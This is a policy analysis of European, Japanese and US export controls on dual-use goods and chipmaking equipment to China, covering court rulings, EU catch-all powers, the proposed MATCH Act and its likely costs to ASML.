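The leading European case is Leifer, a 1995 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on unlicensed deliveries of chemical plant and products to Iraq. The court treated national licence requirements for dual-use goods as restrictions on the freedom to export, but held that security could justify them. Where an export threatened public security, authorities could require applicants to show that the goods were for civil use, and in some circumstances could refuse a licence because the goods were suitable for military use. The ruling therefore gives a government considerable latitude once a valid licence requirement exists, but it is less helpful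 to a ministry that must stretch Article 4 to create one.

A Dutch court convicted a man in connection with unlicensed exports to an institute in Pakistan (Rechtbank Alkmaar, 2005). The goods could help to make WMD, and the institute had known ties to the Khan laboratories, which worked on Pakistan's nuclear programme. Prosecutors would rarely have such clear evidence of a weapons connection in a case about a chip plant.

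A ministry can't count on courts to stay out of security questions altogether. In a case about F-35 fighter parts for Israel, the Dutch state argued that it should have wide discretion on national security and foreign policy. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel*, the minister had to reassess the licence, because Dutch law incorporates international obligations that limit when the state may license military goods. The case is only loosely relevant to an exporter's challenge to a catch-all order, because it concerned military goods and a licence that critics considered too lenient. But the court treated the legal conditions as binding and left the judgement within them to the minister. A Dutch court that took the same approach to Article 4 might accept the ministry's assessment of secret evidence about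 a plant but reject its definition of a WMD use.

In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the Japanese government had acted unlawfully by refusing, because of the COCOM restrictions, to let companies send certain goods to an industrial exhibition in China. The law then allowed such refusals for economic reasons, and the court did not accept that it also covered Cold War strategy. Parliament later made international peace and security a ground for licensing, so the same challenge would fail today. An exporter could still argue that a notice goes beyond the weapons uses specified in METI's orders.

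A more recent case may make Japanese officials cautious. In 2020 police arrested executives of the spray-dryer maker Ohkawara Kakohki for exporting dryers without a licence. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the investigation had been unlawful and that the police had interpreted the control unreasonably. A criminal case based on a broad theory of how phone chips reach missiles would be even riskier, because the Ohkawara dispute was at least about a list entry with a written technical description.

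### What an order can't do

Even a lawful order may achieve little, because it binds only one exporter and stays confidential. A competitor in Eindhoven may not know that officials have stopped a sale, or that they would want to stop its own.

In its 2021 answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government conceded that, strictly speaking, it cannot make other EU member states match its ad hoc orders.

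The buyer could also use a broker. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Netherlands and 14 other member states have extended their brokering rules to unlisted goods, at least for the end uses in Article 4, but Germany and France have not. So if the Dutch ministry blocked a pump shipment, the shared EU rule would not stop a German trader from arranging the sale of an equivalent pump from South Korea to the same plant.

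Suppliers outside Europe are the larger problem. *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, a paper by Bauer and Pandya for a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argues that unilateral controls "may start strong but eventually lose effectiveness" as companies find alternatives. The paper is about US controls, which bind a whole country's exporters. Its argument applies more strongly to an order addressed to one Dutch company, particularly for unlisted goods. A standard pump may have a dozen manufacturers, but there is no alternative supplier for a part that only ASML can make.

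To connect a plant to nuclear missiles, a ministry also needs evidence of what the plant makes and for whom. Intelligence services, often American ones, probably hold much of that information, and a small licensing office can't collect it alone. A foreign intelligence service that provides it may refuse to let officials show it to a company or a judge, and the ministry may struggle to tell whether Washington is sharing everything relevant.

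Officials have some sources of their own. BAFA's guide *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* notes that exporters of dual-use items must keep records for five years, including the end use and end user if known, and hand them over on request. In the Netherlands, a customs team can investigate companies at a minister's request or on specific information. These records might show which plants buy from which suppliers, but are much less likely to show what a plant's customers do with its chips.

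### Adding chip production to the law

The most direct remedy would be to make advanced chip production a forbidden end use. In the EU, lawmakers could add it to the three uses already listed in Article 4(1). Officials could then send an order about the deposition tool or the pump without mentioning weapons, and an exporter that knew what the plant made would have to report the sale.

Adding the new words to Article 4(1) of the regulation would also extend them to technical assistance, brokering and transit, because the rules on all three refer back to the end uses listed there. A separate article, like the one on cyber-surveillance, would not have this effect unless lawmakers also amended those rules.

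Even if lawmakers added to Article 4(1), repairs to the 1980i would remain partly uncovered. The shared rule on technical assistance would apply only to machines on the common EU list, and the Dutch extension would cover only WMD. Lawmakers would have to close that gap separately, or the EU would have to add the older scanners to its list.

The amendment would not cover the sale of AI chips to a data centre, which uses chips but doesn't make them. Controlling that sale would require a rule covering another end use, such as supercomputing, or a military end-use rule that applied to China.

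It would also leave the EU's weak knowledge standard in place. A supplier that avoided learning what a plant made would have nothing to report. To come close to section 744.23, the EU would need a duty to act on suspicion and a rule for plants whose output the supplier can't establish. Each government would still decide its own licence applications.

The Commission could not make this change with its delegated power over the lists, so it would need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) announced an evaluation of the regulation, which might offer a chance to propose the change. According to PwC's *Evaluierung der EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* (2026), the public consultation was due to run until mid-October. The next steps could be slow, since governments failed to agree on the previous revision in December 2018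 and it became law only in 2021.

A Dutch minister could move much faster by issuing another regulation under Article 9. The Netherlands has also used this kind of power against particular countries. In 2021 the government told parliament that it had adopted rules for certain goods going to Egypt, Syria and Iraq because of concerns about repression and human rights. Treating all destinations alike is therefore a policy choice, and the minister could in principle write a rule for chip equipment and parts going to advanced plants in China. The rule would need a workable definition of parts, perhaps by customs code. Under Article 10, other member states could then use any list of items in the rule.

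Japan could probably add the end use without a new act, since METI made the October 2025 reform by amending orders under the existing one. The government would have to justify the addition as necessary for international peace and security, which is roughly how it justified the chip equipment list. A smaller step would be to add chipmaking machines to the specified items. Japanese toolmakers would then have to check their own files for weapons connections before each unlisted sale to China, but a plant that made only phone chips would still pass.

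## Would allies use these powers? From the 2023 understanding to the MATCH Act

The best evidence of what allies would do by choice is what they did in 2023. The United States had introduced its rule on advanced chip plants in October 2022 and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, since Chinese plants could otherwise replace some American tools with Dutch and Japanese ones. In late January 2023, officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington. They never published a text, so outsiders have to infer its terms from what each government did afterwards.

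### What the 2023 understanding produced

Both allies acted fairly quickly. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the first Dutch list followed in September. Both governments relied on existing laws, and neither adopted a rule about chip plants.

In a letter to parliament that March, the Dutch cabinet had said that its aims for controlling chip technology included preventing unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term and preserving Dutch technological leadership (Tweede Kamer, 2023). These aims go well beyond keeping tools out of weapons factories, so the cabinet was open to some of Washington's broader reasoning. But the aim of technological leadership can also justify resisting a control that costs ASML money it would have spent on research.

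The 2023 measures did not cover ASML's older immersion scanners or standard parts, and the Dutch rules on engineers' visits were unclear. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named Chinese chipmakers to which all exports would need a licence.

The Dutch government has since added the older scanners and their specially designed parts to its control list. Over about two years, the allies have thus moved towards the American position on machines, mostly through technical entries, but they have hardly moved on plants.

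### What Chinese customers bought in the meantime

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022, according to the House China committee's 2025 inquiry. Most of these sales were legal. The committee also found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let non-American toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not.

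China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024, and for a little over 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's in its financial year to March 2025. In 2025 China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 33 per cent, or nearly €11 billion of €32.7 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

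The fall may have more to do with timing than with allied controls. Chinese chipmakers had bought ahead of expected restrictions. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A company with three years' supply will buy less whatever the rules are. ASML's sales to other countries may also have grown.

### What the MATCH Act would require

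The MATCH Act is meant to close the remaining gaps with a deadline. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), S. 4281, on 13 April. A week later, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a rewritten version of the House bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

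Under the Senate bill, US officials would first have 60 days to identify the equipment and plants it covers. They would immediately start negotiating with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes covered equipment or parts for it and is not in the group of adversaries. That definition would presumably include the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics.

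Each ally would have to adopt two kinds of control:

- **A countrywide control on key equipment.** Officials would refuse licences to export or service the equipment anywhere in China, whatever the buyer makes. Existing plants that belong to foreign companies are exempt.
- **A control on covered plants.** Officials would refuse licences for almost anything going to these plants, including unlisted goods.

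The countrywide control covers every deep ultraviolet immersion scanner, as well as other tools such as those for cobalt deposition and for etching at very low temperatures. The Netherlands currently restricts immersion scanners only partially (Van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). The Dutch government could still license sales to a Chinese plant that makes 40-nanometre chips for washing machines, but the Senate bill would rule this out.

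For other equipment, officials would ask whether China already makes an adequate substitute. Under the Senate bill, a substitute is adequate only if Chinese or other adversary producers can meet 75 per cent of demand from the adversary countries with tools that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use as the market leader's, considering cost, speed and reliability. If China has reached that point, a ban would mainly reduce allied companies' sales.

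The control on plants is the part that allied catch-alls cannot currently match. It applies to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and to every plant of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and any Chinese toolmaker, even if the plant makes only old chips. The Senate text adds companies with a joint venture, a research agreement or a "similar type of arrangement" with any of these. Read literally, this could cover a European chipmaker that develops a product with Hua Hong. The House substitute leaves out that clause and no longer names Hua Hong or Huawei.

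"Applicable items" for these plants are those that are *or can be made* subject to US export rules. A single American part is enough to qualify an item, as is a single chip presumably made with American technology. Most modern pumps have a controller with a chip in it, so the unlisted pumps that Dutch and Japanese companies can usually ship today would need a licence, and officials would refuse to grant one.

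| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Standard for export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| What triggers US controls | Officials certify that an ally has not matched, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that all allies have matched |
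| Expiry | None | After five years |

If Congress passed the bill on the last day of 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027 under the Senate version and 28 August under the House version. A Dutch minister can add a machine to the national list well within either period, and Japan took about two months from announcing its 2023 entries to enforcing them. Amending the EU's dual-use regulation would take years, so the timetable would push the Netherlands towards national measures even if its government preferred to act through the EU.

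### If an ally declines

The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to the ally's companies. It could claim jurisdiction over their equipment through rules like the existing foreign direct product rule. It could also withhold essential American components from toolmakers that keep selling to China. The House substitute mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint, and ASML's come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. The substitute also suggests removing the exemptions that spare allies' equipment from some US licence requirements.

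Under the House version, Washington would send letters to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, telling them what the new controls require and what the penalties are. Allied ministries use the same kind of informed trigger for their own exporters, but here the US government would be notifying foreign companies, such as one in Veldhoven.

The Senate bill gives the executive branch more room to avoid this step. Officials must certify both that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US security. A Secretary of State in the middle of promising talks could decline to certify this, although the bill does not specify what would happen then. Under the House substitute, US controls follow unless officials can certify that every allied supplier has matched US restrictions. One holdout would prevent certification, but the new controls would apply only to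 allies that had not matched the restrictions.

This difference affects the Dutch fallback plan. If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The Senate text offers some basis for such a request, but the House version offers much less.

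### What "same practical effect" would allow

Under both versions, an ally can adopt policies that differ from American law if they have the "same practical effect", a phrase neither version defines. The Commerce Department's export control chief and the Secretary of State would judge whether an ally's policy qualifies.

The phrase makes compliance legally simple for equipment already on an allied list, because the ally can refuse every licence application for a Chinese-owned plant without changing its law. The Netherlands would need new entries only for equipment that no list covers, such as immersion scanners that aren't precise enough to fall under the current Dutch list.

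The MATCH Act is more flexible than the existing US rule for some immersion scanners, which relaxes US jurisdiction only if the exporting country has put the machine on a list. The Act's test is whether Chinese customers get the machine, so an ally could meet it with a catch-all order if its law allowed one.

Allied catch-alls usually wouldn't match the control on plants, because they require a link to weapons that many of the covered plants may not have. An ally can choose how to achieve the "same practical effect", but it still needs the legal power to do so. To match the control, the Dutch government would need something like an Article 9 rule, and Japan would need to amend its orders.

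The two texts also differ in how informal a policy can be. The Senate bill accepts "other policies", which might include an understanding in which ASML and its suppliers stop certain sales without a legal order. The House substitute refers to "other controls and licensing policies", which suggests official measures. An informal arrangement would be fragile in any case, because a small supplier outside it could take over the sales.

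Whether case-by-case licensing could qualify may depend on whether the standard is a policy of denial or a presumption of denial. Suppose Dutch officials refuse 19 applications for covered plants and approve the twentieth, for a replacement part for a line that makes 28-nanometre chips. A presumption of denial allows for that approval because an applicant can overcome it, while a policy of denial leaves no obvious room for it. The House wording would probably let the Netherlands keep deciding applications individually, provided that it refused nearly all of them.

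Washington would have to see those decisions to judge them. The Dutch foreign ministry will not tell journalists how many licences for China it has refused, so certification would depend on the ministry sharing data privately. In June, Baumgartner filed a later version of the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. This version makes such sharing easier by letting US officials submit their certifications to Congress in confidence. It also directs them to consult allies when they identify equipment and plants.

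With confidential certification, an ally could quietly tighten its licensing to satisfy Washington and truthfully tell Beijing that its law had not changed. This is probably the most realistic way for a reluctant government to comply, but a new minister could relax the policy just as quietly. The House text addresses this risk by requiring officials to reimpose US controls within 60 days if they find that an ally has weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices".

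The Senate bill would have US negotiators seek controls on all servicing at covered plants, but its test for certifying an ally refers only to exports to those plants. An ally might therefore be certified even if its engineers still repaired unlisted machines there. This gap does not extend to key equipment, because the definition of a countrywide control includes servicing of that equipment.

### Where the bill stands

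The defence bill passes every year, so sponsors often attach measures to it that might not get a vote of their own. By mid-July there was a move to add three export control bills, including the MATCH Act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, leaving the two chambers to negotiate a common text (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

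On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. In this account, the negotiated text keeps the Senate's 150 days but softens the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China.

The concession may be smaller than it seems. The House substitute also requires only a licence for servicing, but US officials would have to certify each year that they or the ally review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as exports. If the final text keeps that provision, regulators could deny most of ASML's servicing applications.

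The MATCH Act was not law on 8 December 2026, and its passage was uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published that day, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has called the proposal too broad and said it might be dropped from the defence bill and delayed until 2027. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on the way to Washington to lobby against the proposal.

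### The case for a deadline

In the bill's opening section, the sponsors argue that the United States and its allies jointly control the machines needed to make advanced chips, and that China exploits the differences between their rules. Blocking an American export achieves little if a Japanese company can ship a tool that does the same job. The sponsors name five Chinese chipmakers whose work they consider especially important to China's merging of civil and military industry.

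The record gives this argument some weight. Nearly four years after the 2023 understanding, talks without a deadline have not produced a facility-based control in Europe or Japan. A Dutch or Japanese supplier can still send many unlisted goods to a plant that its American competitors cannot supply. Chinese customers bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment during that time.

The Senate text also calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path", so the sponsors can present the threat as a last resort that makes negotiation serious. The extension is available only if an ally is taking verifiable steps of its own, which rewards a government that has started to act.

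American toolmakers have an interest in a common standard because they currently face the strictest rules, while Tokyo Electron can compete for some of the orders they have to turn down. The House substitute protects them in two ways. US officials may not grant an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and nothing in the Act directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice.

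But those companies would also lose business, because a countrywide control would end sales of some tools that American firms can now supply to older Chinese plants. The market would shrink even if the ban applied equally to every toolmaker. A toolmaker could sensibly support matching controls on sales to advanced plants and oppose the rest.

In mid-2026 Sjoerdsma had to answer parliamentary questions about a Bloomberg report that American officials were worried about extreme ultraviolet technology reaching China despite the export restrictions. Even if the worry was unfounded, officials who suspect that technology is getting past the controls will be less willing to trust an ally's confidential, case-by-case decisions.

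### Why the Dutch and the Commission object

The Dutch object mainly to the US deciding what ASML can export. The foreign ministry has called the bill's extraterritorial provisions unacceptable and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, considers such reach inappropriate between partners. According to Quell, Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill became law.

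Sjoerdsma has also said that Dutch companies decide for themselves which countries they export to (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That is an overstatement, because his government requires licences for ASML's immersion scanners and can refuse them. The argument is stronger when based on accountability. Dutch ministers answer to a Dutch parliament for how they balance security and trade, and a Dutch company can challenge their decisions in a Dutch court, but neither safeguard applies to a rule written in Washington.

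In early December, the Dutch parliament also sent Congress a letter arguing that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports on the letter and describes the effort as unusually coordinated. Such broad opposition makes it harder for any Dutch minister to adopt the American standard openly, even one who agrees with it.

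The European Commission objects to allies imposing export restrictions on each other. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on restrictions through consultation, IO+ reports. Sjoerdsma has been working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If that fails, the Dutch plan to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly with countermeasures, according to the Reuters report that Ma cites. The bill also matters to the Commission because it addresses each supplier country separately, which gives the Netherlands a reason to bargain alone.

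Japan's position is harder to document, though the bill would affect it as directly. Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon all sell equipment that the bill could cover. METI's advisers thought it unrealistic to strictly control all dual-use technology, which suggests that the ministry would dislike a ban on every pump for a named plant. But Japan has kept extending its own controls, and it may well prefer a negotiated list of machines and plants that it can adopt under its own law. This is an inference from Japan's earlier policy, and the government may decide that its relationship with Washington matters more.

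China argues that Washington is using domestic law to govern trade between other countries. Beijing denounced the plan to put the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute of China's commerce ministry, told the Global Times that the United States was placing its own authority above other countries' sovereignty. China has a large stake in the outcome, but its argument is close to the Dutch government's. The two governments disagree about whether the Netherlands should restrict the machines at all.

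### What it would cost

Estimates of the effect on ASML vary with their assumptions. Up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. In early December JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced tools to disappear if the restrictions took effect.

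Dassen's figure is large for servicing alone. If China provides a fifth of ASML's revenue, the figure would be about three-quarters of the company's revenue there. It probably includes some sales of new machines that customers would not buy without support. JP Morgan's number may be lower because the bank assumed some sales elsewhere, or a weaker law.

A 10 or 15 per cent loss of revenue would hurt ASML without threatening its survival. The company has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography and has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Smaller suppliers get less attention in the debate but may be more exposed, particularly if they depend on a few Chinese customers. A control that reduces suppliers' revenue can still be justified, but the larger the loss, the larger the security benefit needs to be.

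### Whether China would build its own tools sooner

The Dutch government fears that the bill would speed up China's development of its own equipment, and there is a good economic argument that it would. A Chinese plant that can buy a proven ASML scanner has little reason to risk its production on a domestic one. If it can't buy ASML's scanners, it has to help the domestic toolmaker improve, and toolmakers learn a great deal from customers that run their machines every day.

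The sponsors reply that China already has strong reasons to replace foreign tools and has spent years trying, so more pressure may not add much. They also argue that the bill would hinder the substitution effort itself by cutting off foreign components for Chinese toolmakers. Section 744.23 already restricts listed American parts for these companies, and restricting parts from allied suppliers could add considerably to that.

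Market shares partly fit both arguments. Chinese firms have gained market share in dry etching in recent years, including under American controls, but they remain far behind in the most difficult kinds of deposition. This is consistent with controls encouraging substitution where the technology is within reach and delaying China where it isn't. Neither side can settle the matter from these figures, because nobody can observe how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have progressed without controls.

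The Senate bill's 75 per cent test is a partial answer, since it excludes tools that China can already make well and in volume, unless the bill names them. But the test measures China's ability only as of the date of enactment. If a Chinese company caught up in 2029, allied toolmakers would still have to refuse sales that no longer mattered. The House version has an annual review and does not fix that date, which is more sensible in such a fast-changing market.

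The stockpiles make servicing more important than new sales. CXMT and YMTC could keep expanding for years with the machines they have, but yields at Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, according to IO+, which counts more than 300 ASML systems in the country. If that estimate is right, a servicing ban would affect production sooner than any ban on new machines. It would also give Chinese engineers, some of whom would succeed, an urgent reason to learn to repair the scanners themselves.

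### Retaliation and American consistency

China has repeatedly answered foreign restrictions with its own export controls, and a ban on servicing would threaten its most important chip plants. Retaliation is therefore a real risk, though it is hard to predict which European industries would suffer.

Companies in allied countries could face less legal risk in China if their own governments imposed the controls. China's Blocking Rules let its government forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers improper interference in trade with third countries, and they let Chinese companies claim damages. ASML could face such a claim if it stopped repairing a scanner because of an American order. It would be in a better position if the Dutch government had refused the licence under Dutch law, since a country's control of its own exports is not extraterritorial. This gives the Netherlands some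 reason to match the controls if it believes the alternative is an American order, although China could then blame the Dutch government directly.

European critics also doubt that Washington will follow its own policy. Members of the European Parliament such as Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange have argued that selective enforcement could erode trust in American technology leadership, and critics point to Nvidia's continued sales of AI chips to China. According to Faisal, Washington still allows some of Nvidia's H200 processors into China case by case, though the company has stopped selling them, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. It seems inconsistent to bar ASML from servicing a machine that might one day make an inferior version of a chip that Washington is willing to license.

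The affiliates rule, which the United States suspended as part of trade talks with China, is probably better evidence for the critics. An ally that had matched the rule at some cost to its own companies would have been left enforcing it alone. The MATCH Act barely addresses this risk. It lets US officials relax controls on an ally that has matched US restrictions and reimpose them if the ally weakens its own, but it gives the ally no equivalent remedy if the United States changes its policy.

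Congress would reduce the inconsistency if it passed all three bills together. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. Putting controls into statute would also make it harder for a president to trade them away. That gives allies a good reason to support the package, though not the threat against them that comes with it.

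### What allies have offered instead

The Dutch alternative is voluntary cooperation with individual licensing. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer in 2024, the government told parliament that security is decisive in each licence decision, but that it also considers the level playing field and stays in close contact with other countries to protect it. In other answers from the same period, it said that it constantly monitors the risks and can change its policy as technology changes. It followed through, at least for machines, when it extended the list in April 2025.

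In June 2026 the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, the UK and Australia have signed as well. This coordination is useful, but it doesn't block exports of parts such as pumps to advanced Chinese plants. Darroch reports that the Dutch government hoped joining would reassure Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Scott's decision to include the MATCH Act suggests that the reassurance was not enough.

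Sjoerdsma said in November that talks with Washington were making good progress, but he did not disclose what the Netherlands had offered. A bargain is conceivable. The Dutch could refuse by default to license listed equipment for an agreed set of advanced plants, and write an Article 9 rule for the parts and servicing that matter most. The United States could drop Hua Hong's older plants and the clause on business partners from the bill, and promise to consult the Dutch before relaxing its own controls. Each step would rely on powers that the two governments already have or that the bill's sponsors could still add to it.
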